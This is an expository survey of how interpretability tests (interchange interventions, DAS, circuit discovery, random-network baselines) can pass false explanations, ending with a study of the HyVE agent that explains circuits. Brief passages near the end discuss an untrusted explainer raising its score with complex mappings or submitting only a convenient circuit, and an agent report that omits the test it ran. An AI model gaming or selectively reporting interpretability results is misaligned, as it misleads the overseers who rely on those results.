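Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect-object task. They chose an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this layer. Makelov's team used DAS to train one direction in the layer's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it. Each direction was supposed to carry the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The team then patched each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

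| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A figure above 100% in the middle column means that the patch reversed the preference between the names on average. The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the two-neuron example: it has an effect that the whole layer lacks, and most of that effect disappears without the disconnected part. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. (Later components together read every direction in the residual stream, so for this test the team counted a direction as disconnected if the three name movers'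 queries ignore it.)

The team tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so memorisation doesn't explain these results. They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, in which training can't have stored the position signal, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They therefore expect such a direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

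The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the model's answers about facts such as the Eiffel Tower's city, but the effect again depended on the disconnected part of the direction. They also studied ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP layer's weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along a single direction closely matched ROME's edits, but it failed almost completely without the disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer had stored the fact.

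### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accepted the mathematics but rejected the word "illusion". Activations vary with the inputs, and some of this variation can fall in dimensions that have no effect on the next layer. A good direction can therefore have a large disconnected part, and a check that removes this part may reject the direction.

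Wu and colleagues' example is a toy network from the paper they were criticising. The network copies its input $x$ to its first and third neurons, keeps the second at 0, and has output weights of 0, 2 and 1, so it outputs $x$. The third neuron clearly carries the signal, and patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output to 5. But the neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculated that patching along the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output only to 1.8.

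This calculation leaves out a rescaling step. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. Wu and colleagues mention that the original experiments rescaled it, and expect rescaling to make the loss larger. In fact, rescaling removes the loss, and the output becomes 5. But $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network, then passes the check too. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects it, and every remainder lies along that direction. The example therefore shows that the check can fail to separate a good direction from a bad one, but not that the check is too strict. The problem is much less severe in a GPT-2 MLP layer, which has 768 outputs.

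Wu and colleagues also argued that an IIA of 4.2% meant DAS had found nothing. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right, and they had seen IIAs of around 85% in Alpaca, a larger language model. They thought the logit measure made a failed result look successful. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with this much effect would together change the answer.

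The reply's own experiments support Makelov and colleagues on this point. When Wu and colleagues applied DAS to single attention heads in the same layer, every head had an IIA of about 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. They got a high score only when they used many heads together. A very low IIA for one component is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part.

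Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may show only that some patch can force a particular answer.

The two sides agree that the direction in the residual stream is a real finding, but they still disagree about the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might contain two meaningful signals that always cancel. In the two-neuron example, patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 1, and patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 1. The unpatched network behaves the same whether we describe the pair as two opposing signals or as no signal at all. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that every such layer would contain two strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They seem right, especially given the result with random weights,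 but patching can't settle the question.

### When any mapping is allowed

DAS restricts the search to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a perfect causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, for swaps between real inputs, under these assumptions:

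- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the whole input. An unrestricted mapping can therefore compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then set the activations to values that make the network output it. Since the mapping itself computes the algorithm, the match is not evidence of how the network computes its output.

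The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task on Pythia language models with random weights and 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's only variable records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. With a reversible neural network as the mapping, IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping achieved nearly perfect IIA before and after that point.

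In a smaller task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation, meaning that the inputs were equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer stored the two comparisons separately there. With the non-linear mapping, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about which layers stored the comparisons separately.

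The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that training will find it. For an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of mapping, which the team attributes to the mapping being too small. In the indirect-object task, the mapping generalised to new prompts with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names hadn't appeared in training, apparently because the mapping had learned facts about particular names. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed the false match in that case.

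### What justifies a limit

A rotation only chooses the axes along which the experimenter swaps values, so it can't work as a lookup table. For the test to succeed, the network must separate the variable's values along some axis, and later layers must respond to changes along it. Some explanations can therefore fail the test, which makes passing it informative. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with rotations roughly followed the model's ability at the task and came close to 100% only after full training. But IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a rotation can apparently learn a little of the task too.

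The usual justification for this limit is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store variables along straight directions. The architecture gives this some support, because attention heads and MLP layers read the residual stream through matrix multiplication, which can pick out a direction in one step. But MLP layers can also combine what they read non-linearly, and researchers have found variables that networks seem to store non-linearly. A test limited to rotations can reject a correct explanation that involves such a variable. Using DAS with rotations as evidence for the hypothesis would also be circular.

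Sutter and colleagues found no general rule for limiting the mapping's complexity, and recommend deciding case by case. Researchers likewise never agreed on how powerful to make *probes*, small models trained to read a variable out of a network's activations. It helps to fix the type of mapping before the search, repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, and test on inputs that differ substantially from the training data. If an untrusted explainer is allowed to choose the mapping after seeing the scores, it can raise its score by making the mapping more complex.

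A newer theory identifies changes of representation that keep an explanation valid (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026). It assumes the explanation was valid to begin with, so it can't supply the missing justification.

### Linear mappings that join unrelated features

Limiting the mapping to linear functions still lets false explanations pass, as the MLP direction in GPT-2 suggests. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of the problem in *Parasite Features*. For example, one direction in a language model might separate sentences by the subject's gender, while another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can join the two, so that swapping in "woman" for "man" makes the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are", although no competent model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

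They proved that a reversible linear mapping can always make such a link if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and each group is compact enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found the link between gender and verb number with a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The mapping rotates the activations and then applies a general linear function to two coordinates. Nobody would seriously propose that the model links gender to verb number, so it does no harm if that explanation falsely passes the test.

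Their other example is an explanation that researchers had seriously proposed, that Llama 3.1 8B might use a variable for carrying the one when it adds 27 and 64. If so, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, which involves no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping found two dimensions that produced the predicted changes. When the team deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% intact and an average of 99.12% when they deleted two random dimensions instead.

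The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions to add. The authors note that self-repair could hide some of the damage, so the deletion isn't conclusive. But they could also link the same carry signal to changes other than 10 in the answer, which would be hard to explain if the mapping had found the real carrying mechanism. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps stored non-linearly.

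The team moved activations around the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs to see how false links differed from genuine ones. In both false cases, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, a single axis could both separate the inputs and change the output.

Sutter and colleagues change the dispute about GPT-2 by treating the earlier illusion as a special case. They object that the mapping joins causally unrelated directions, whether or not the network ignores one of them. Their criterion avoids the problem that good directions can have disconnected parts. But they define "causally unrelated" only informally, so someone still has to judge whether the network connects the two directions in normal use.

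### Patches that create abnormal activations

In the two-neuron example, the patch sets $h_2$ to 1, although it is 0 on every real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues, shows that such states are hard to avoid. If a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. With enough swaps, patching produces points outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. The team also measured abnormal activations in real uses of three methods, including Boundless DAS.

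An abnormal state is harmless if, for example, later layers respond only to a coordinate's sign. In the team's example of a harmful state, a small network adds up three units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. Real class-A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and no real input activates the third. The experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to each of two class-B inputs. Both change to class A, as predicted, but one does so only because the patch activates the third unit.

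In an extended version of the network, the same patch has another hidden effect. The network's classification of the patched input switches to a third class once a signal from the context exceeds 0.75, but for real inputs the signal must exceed 1.25. A test that used only weak context signals would miss this difference.

The proposed remedy is to penalise abnormal activations while training the mapping. For each swap, the experimenter finds real inputs to which the algorithm assigns the values that the variables should have after the swap, and averages their activations to get a target $\bar h$. If $\hat h$ is the patched activation, the training objective becomes

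$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left[\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - \bar h\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, \bar h)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{DAS}}$ measures how badly the outputs match the algorithm and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to normal without lowering IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, the team trained the mapping on a version of the penalty alone. The distance between patched and normal activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Mappings trained this way also worked better on classes that they hadn't seen.

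Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller deviations reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't rule them out, and that the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful deviations. They recommend reporting how far patches move the activations and repeating the test in different contexts. A normal-looking activation doesn't prove a genuine link either. When a mapping joins two unrelated features, the patched activation may be one the network often produces, but on other inputs.

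## Different circuits that pass the same test

People who accept an explanation because it passed a test usually assume that incompatible explanations would have failed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search the possible explanations systematically.

### Searching a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1). It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation of the network must state which neurons and connections matter and which logical operation, such as AND or OR, each neuron performs.

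The team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron an operation consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler operations, and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

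These counts include explanations that barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list all the interpretations of one circuit from a similar XOR network, in which two neurons, P and Q, feed the output neuron. The output neuron computes "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in another. The two disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four possible inputs. An experimenter could rule out one of them by forcing both neurons to 0. Two of the algorithms that matched this network, "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is false that both or neither are 1", are also the same rule written in two ways. They use the same neurons but swap the meanings of high and low activations.

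Other rival explanations place the same step in different neurons, so they conflict however they are worded. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. When the team increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered the numbers, but only up to four operations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

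*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces the problem to an A OR B network like the earlier one, in which both components copy the input. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are both perfectly faithful under zero ablation. They are also the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help. Because A and B are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can favor one circuit over the other.

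A different intervention can distinguish these circuits. Forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1 on every input, but the circuit containing only B still predicts that the output will equal the input. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components. As long as one candidate predicts every result correctly, adding interventions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

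### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run the same search repeatedly and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a task that requires only copying. Each prompt lists sixteen unrelated words and then repeats the first five, and the model must produce the sixth.

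The team sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition, with new prompts each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

All 75 circuits passed two tests. Each did better than every one of 100 random sets with the same number of connections. When the team ablated only the circuit, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six.

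But the circuits had surprisingly little in common. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either one, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger, so a researcher who ran the search once per band could easily have concluded that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

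Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that connections found in only one condition aren't specialised for that condition. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Specialised connections should have helped much less on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point. In every model above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

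The team also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt (the donor) into another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time. Whether both prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token in the prompt determined whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. In six networks, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those networks, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%. The connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

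This is good evidence against separate circuits for rare and common words, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism. In the A OR B network, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B would both pass a transfer test, even though the network has two routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't determined whether the models contain several independent routes. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The team attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, matching a verb to its subject, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger.

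A more lenient test would have hidden much of the variation. When the team kept every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit, as tests that ablate whole components do, the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions rose by 85 percentage points in the largest model.

### Necessary for this task, or for every task?

A random set of connections is an easy opponent, since it may not even form a path from input to output. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether ablating a circuit does more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of each type of component. They define necessity as

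$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact network}}$$

If a network scores 90% intact, 75% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 45/90, or 50%.

Li and Subramani also measured two properties that necessity tests don't measure. A circuit is *consistent* if the same parts matter from prompt to prompt, and *specific* if ablating it lowers performance on its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

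For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They did the same with individual MLP neurons. They estimated effects with two related methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). The specificity figures below come from zero ablation.

| Parts | Method | Consistency: median share of a prompt's selected parts that are in the task's circuit | Specificity: extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit |
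|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers had clearly positive necessity on every task except Boolean logic, but they were hardly specific, since ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage on average. Circuits of neurons were far more specific, except on the indirect-object task, where ablating the circuit had no effect. But the neurons that mattered varied so much between prompts that the task's circuit covered little of what the network used on any one prompt.

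Circuit size explains part of the overlap. The top 10% of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components is about 23 components, and the model has only 26 MLP layers. MLP layers made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models, so circuits for any two tasks would almost inevitably share most of their MLP layers. A network with most of its MLP layers set to zero would also probably fail at almost any task.

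Zero ablation caused false fails in known-answer networks, so it could have distorted these results too. Li and Subramani therefore repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and their conclusions held.

The circuits also depended more on the search method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

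The claim "addition needs these components" may still be true, but a high necessity score doesn't justify calling them the network's addition circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers that plausibly contribute to many kinds of tasks.

### Tests with a null hypothesis

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) turned comparisons like these into formal pass-or-fail tests. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the network's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is needed. The null hypothesis of one strict test is that the circuit and the full network are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. Looser tests check whether the circuit does better than random circuits of the same size.

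The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. The circuits built into compiled networks met the criteria well, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

In the strict test, a circuit passes unless the data refute the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. In the other test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than a random one, and the circuit passes only if the data refute it. A larger sample then makes it easier for a good circuit to pass, but this test rules out very little, since all 75 copying circuits would pass it.

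*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a stricter baseline, an untrained network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

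The equivalent check in interpretability is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If $B$ is the number of random copies and $m$ is the number whose explanations score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}$$

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper reports a test of this on BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 film reviews. Probes trained on each layer's activations could tell positive from negative reviews much better than chance, which would normally suggest that BERT represents sentiment. But probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies also did well, and no layer of the real model was significantly better. Random layers can pass on information already present in the words, so a probe can find it even if the network hasn't computed anything.

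Intervention tests, like probing, can give positive results on untrained networks. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logical operation, and unrestricted mappings can match an algorithm to an untrained language model. Comparing results with those from an untrained network can reveal this problem, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls that check a low bar. An explanation that passes depends on something the network learned, but many competing explanations may pass too.

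### Repeating the search, not just the test

The check requires running the whole method again on each random network, because the search itself can produce a good score. Suppose none of a network's 144 heads matters for a task, and sampling noise gives their measured effects a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A randomly chosen head will have a measured effect of 0 on average, but the best of the 144 will appear to have an effect of about 2.6 points. Comparing that head with random heads would make it look important. A fair test would compare it with the best head from another search in which there is nothing to find.

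An experimenter can check whether a circuit's score comes from the search alone by randomly reassigning the labels that the search relies on, repeating the entire selection and scoring the winner. If winners under shuffled labels score as well as the original, the original's score is evidence only of how hard the experimenter searched.

Testing on new data is another protection. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads that make Pythia-410M sensitive to the amount of evidence on each side of a question. They selected heads using prompts with long strings of the letters B and C in different proportions, searching for sets that would remove the effect of the proportions when set to zero and reproduce it when patched with average outputs from prompts with the opposite proportions.

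They then tested eight selected heads on a task in ordinary language. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Zeroing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on average. Zeroing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.8 points.

Luck in the selection can't easily explain this difference, since the two kinds of prompt have so little in common. Matching the layers also rules out that the selected heads merely came from more influential layers. But both tasks ended in a yes-or-no answer, and the heads may matter whenever the model chooses between "yes" and "no". The comparison with random heads doesn't address this, because random heads would rarely have that role. Repeating the search with shuffled letter proportions would be a better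 test, because it could still favour heads that strongly influence yes-or-no answers. If ablating those heads also lowered the score by about 8 points, the original result would be little reason to think that the selected heads weigh evidence.

### When several explanations are good enough

One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which look different but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider the similar view that an explanation of a neural network is good if it helps people predict or control the network, and that several explanations may do so equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, but points out that anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network really implements still needs evidence that singles one out.

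Whether the reply is enough depends on what the explanation is for. If someone wants a smaller substitute for the network on familiar prompts, or wants to predict the network's answers on inputs like those already tested, any faithful circuit will do, and the smallest is probably the best choice.

Predictions about unfamiliar inputs are riskier, because rival explanations such as "not P" and "Q and not P" can disagree on them. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know every route that can produce it, including backups. To avoid harming other behaviours, they also need a circuit specific to that behaviour, and most of the circuits of heads and MLP layers that Li and Subramani found would be poor targets.

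Other uses only require the circuits to agree on one point. If a bank wants to know whether a model uses applicants' gender when it assesses loans, it doesn't need a unique circuit, as long as all the circuits that pass the test lead to the same conclusion about gender. It therefore helps to report every explanation that fits, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, though in a language model researchers can only sample them. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them select. This identifies the stable parts of a circuit but can leave out an alternative circuit that most searches miss.

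An untrusted explainer may also bias the sample. If one passing circuit uses gender and another doesn't, the explainer can submit only the second. The test wouldn't reveal the omission, because the submitted circuit does pass, so the bank would have to search for other passing circuits itself.

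## An agent that explains circuits and tests its own explanations

Search methods such as ACDC and MechRL return a list of connections, but someone still has to work out what each component does. Language-model agents can now attempt this. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, by Ayan Antik Khan and colleagues (June 2026), introduced one such agent, *HyVE* (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). HyVE takes a circuit that has already been located and explains every component in it. For each explanation, it designs an intervention test, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the explanation has passed.

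### From observation to verdict

HyVE handles one component at a time. A language model carries out three stages, following written instructions:

1. *Observation.* The model measures the component's activations or attention without intervening, and summarises what it finds.
2. *Hypothesis.* It states in English what the component computes, which positions it reads and what it passes on.
3. *Validation.* It plans an intervention and the result to expect if the hypothesis is correct. It then writes the code, runs it and answers "support" or "refute". The instructions tell it to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

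If a test refutes a hypothesis, the model proposes a new one, up to a limit of three. If none passes, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. Once the model has covered the whole circuit, it gives each component a role label and a one-sentence description, then describes the task the circuit performs.

One of the test networks is a trained version of the letter-x program, with an MLP that marks each x and a later head that averages the marks. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE found that the MLP's output for x was a distance of about 2.65 from its outputs for other letters, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart from each other. It hypothesised that the MLP detects whether a token is x. To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an x with the output for another letter, and then did the reverse. The swaps had 97% and 99% of the full effect, and HyVE concluded that the hypothesis was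 supported.

This is a good test because the hypothesis predicts a particular change in each direction, and an MLP with a different role would be unlikely to produce both.

The agent planned a weaker test for the second component, the averaging head. It hypothesized that the head reads the marks at earlier positions and writes the running fraction of x's. It planned to replace the head's output with its mean and check whether the effect varied with that fraction. Khan and colleagues rate this as only a partial test, because it can show that the head matters for the fraction but not how the head computes it. In its final description, the agent wrote that the head attends mainly to the x's, but the head attends equally to every position so far.

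A different intervention could have exposed the mistake. For the input x a c x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1. An experimenter could keep these marks but replace the head's attention weights with those it has on the input a x x a. The table compares the head's real behaviour with that of a head that gives each x three times the weight of any other letter.

| How the head attends | Weights from x a c x | Output | Weights from a x x a | Output |
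|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Mainly to x | 3/8, 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/4 |

The swap changes the output only if the head favours x. The planned test, mean ablation, would support either explanation, because it removes the head's whole output and the effect varies with the fraction in both cases. Just reading the attention weights would also have shown whether the head favours x.

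### Eighty-four circuits with known roles

Khan and colleagues could identify this mistake because Gupta and colleagues had trained the network to match a known program. They used 84 such networks to build a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, and matched each of the 163 circuit components to the program step it carries out. They left out the indirect-object task because an agent might remember the published circuit. The circuits are small, averaging about two components and containing at most ten.

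Each component has one of five role labels:

| Label | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms a value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property and gives a yes or no | 15 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

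Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored the written descriptions as wrong (0), partly correct (1) or correct (2). The team kept the lower of the two scores and rescaled it to a maximum of 1. The models also marked each description of the overall task as right or wrong. Their scores agreed well with those of human raters on a sample.

| Model running HyVE | Role labels correct | Description quality | Task descriptions correct |
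|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The scores for role labels are less impressive than they look, because a component's type narrows down its role. In this benchmark, all mappers, combiners and indicators are MLPs, and all aggregators and routers are attention heads. Labeling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen did barely better than this simple rule, and the best model beat the rule by 15 percentage points.

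The task descriptions are also an imperfect measure of the explanations, because HyVE shows the model examples of the network's inputs and outputs and tells it to prioritize these if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. A model can often work out from a few examples that a network computes the fraction of x's, without knowing how the network does it.

A comparison with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, supports this interpretation. Khan and colleagues ran it on 31 of the circuits, using the same Claude model as HyVE but none of HyVE's fixed stages. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same share as HyVE, although it ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 cases it relied on observations alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. HyVE did better on role labels and descriptions of components.

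### Plans that miss the claim

HyVE's instructions require an intervention for every hypothesis, but the intervention may have little to do with the hypothesis. Two human raters read the test plans for 17 components and scored each plan 2 if it tested the hypothesis directly, 1 if it did so partially or indirectly, and 0 if it didn't test it at all. The table shows averages of the lower rating for each plan. It also shows how often the agent's code ran without an error across the whole benchmark.

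| Model running HyVE | Test plans (out of 2) | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.71 | 62% |

The hypotheses were usually reasonable, in that they followed from the observations. For each of the three commercial models, a rater judged that the observations fully supported 16 of the 17 hypotheses. The quality of the plans is more subjective, and the two raters' agreement on it was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But when language models rated every plan in the benchmark, they ranked the four agents in the same order.

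One circuit labels each word in a message as spam or not, so that "Hi offer free" becomes "not spam, spam, spam". Its first MLP checks whether the current word is on a list of spam keywords. An agent observed that the MLP was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons accounted for most of the activity. It hypothesised that the MLP detects spam patterns by combining information from previous words. It planned to patch the MLP's output at the spam words, ablate one neuron and see whether performance dropped.

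Performance should drop whether the MLP uses the previous words or only the current one, so the plan doesn't test the main claim. A better test would patch in the MLP's output at "offer" from a message with different words before it. None of these patches should change the label if the MLP only looks up the current word, but some should if the label depends on a pattern in the previous words.

The agent's plan for another circuit didn't test any part of its hypothesis. The circuit multiplies each number in a list by the list's length, which an MLP computes. The agent hypothesised that this MLP applies a non-linear transformation to each token. It proposed to ablate the MLP's three most active neurons and measure the effect of a fourth. An effect would show that those neurons matter, but not that the transformation is non-linear.

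GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed, often because it mishandled the dimensions of the activation arrays or called a library function incorrectly. As a result, it left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other two commercial models did.

Code can also run without errors and measure the wrong thing. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research by re-running it, and applied it to 30 projects by people and by AI agents. In one project, the code meant to validate the data only checked whether items were on a list, not whether they suited the task. In another, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. The re-run gave 0.72, and the figures differed because the first agent had used only some of the examples. The higher figure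 is stronger evidence for the circuit, but the original report didn't describe the test that the agent had run.

### How often is a supported hypothesis wrong?

Khan and colleagues do not report how often HyVE marked a wrong hypothesis as supported, which is the number that matters most for deciding whether to rely on its verdicts. They count the components that ended with a supported hypothesis and separately score the final descriptions, but don't combine the two.

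The published scores suggest that false passes were fairly common. Claude reached a supported hypothesis for more components than any other model, but its descriptions averaged only 0.58 for quality. A fully correct description scores 1, so at least two-fifths of them must have been partly or completely wrong. Some of those may describe components for which Claude never found a supported hypothesis, and others may have lost accuracy when Claude condensed the hypothesis into one sentence. The judges were also strict. But unless these factors account for nearly all the low scores, many of the supported hypotheses contained mistakes.

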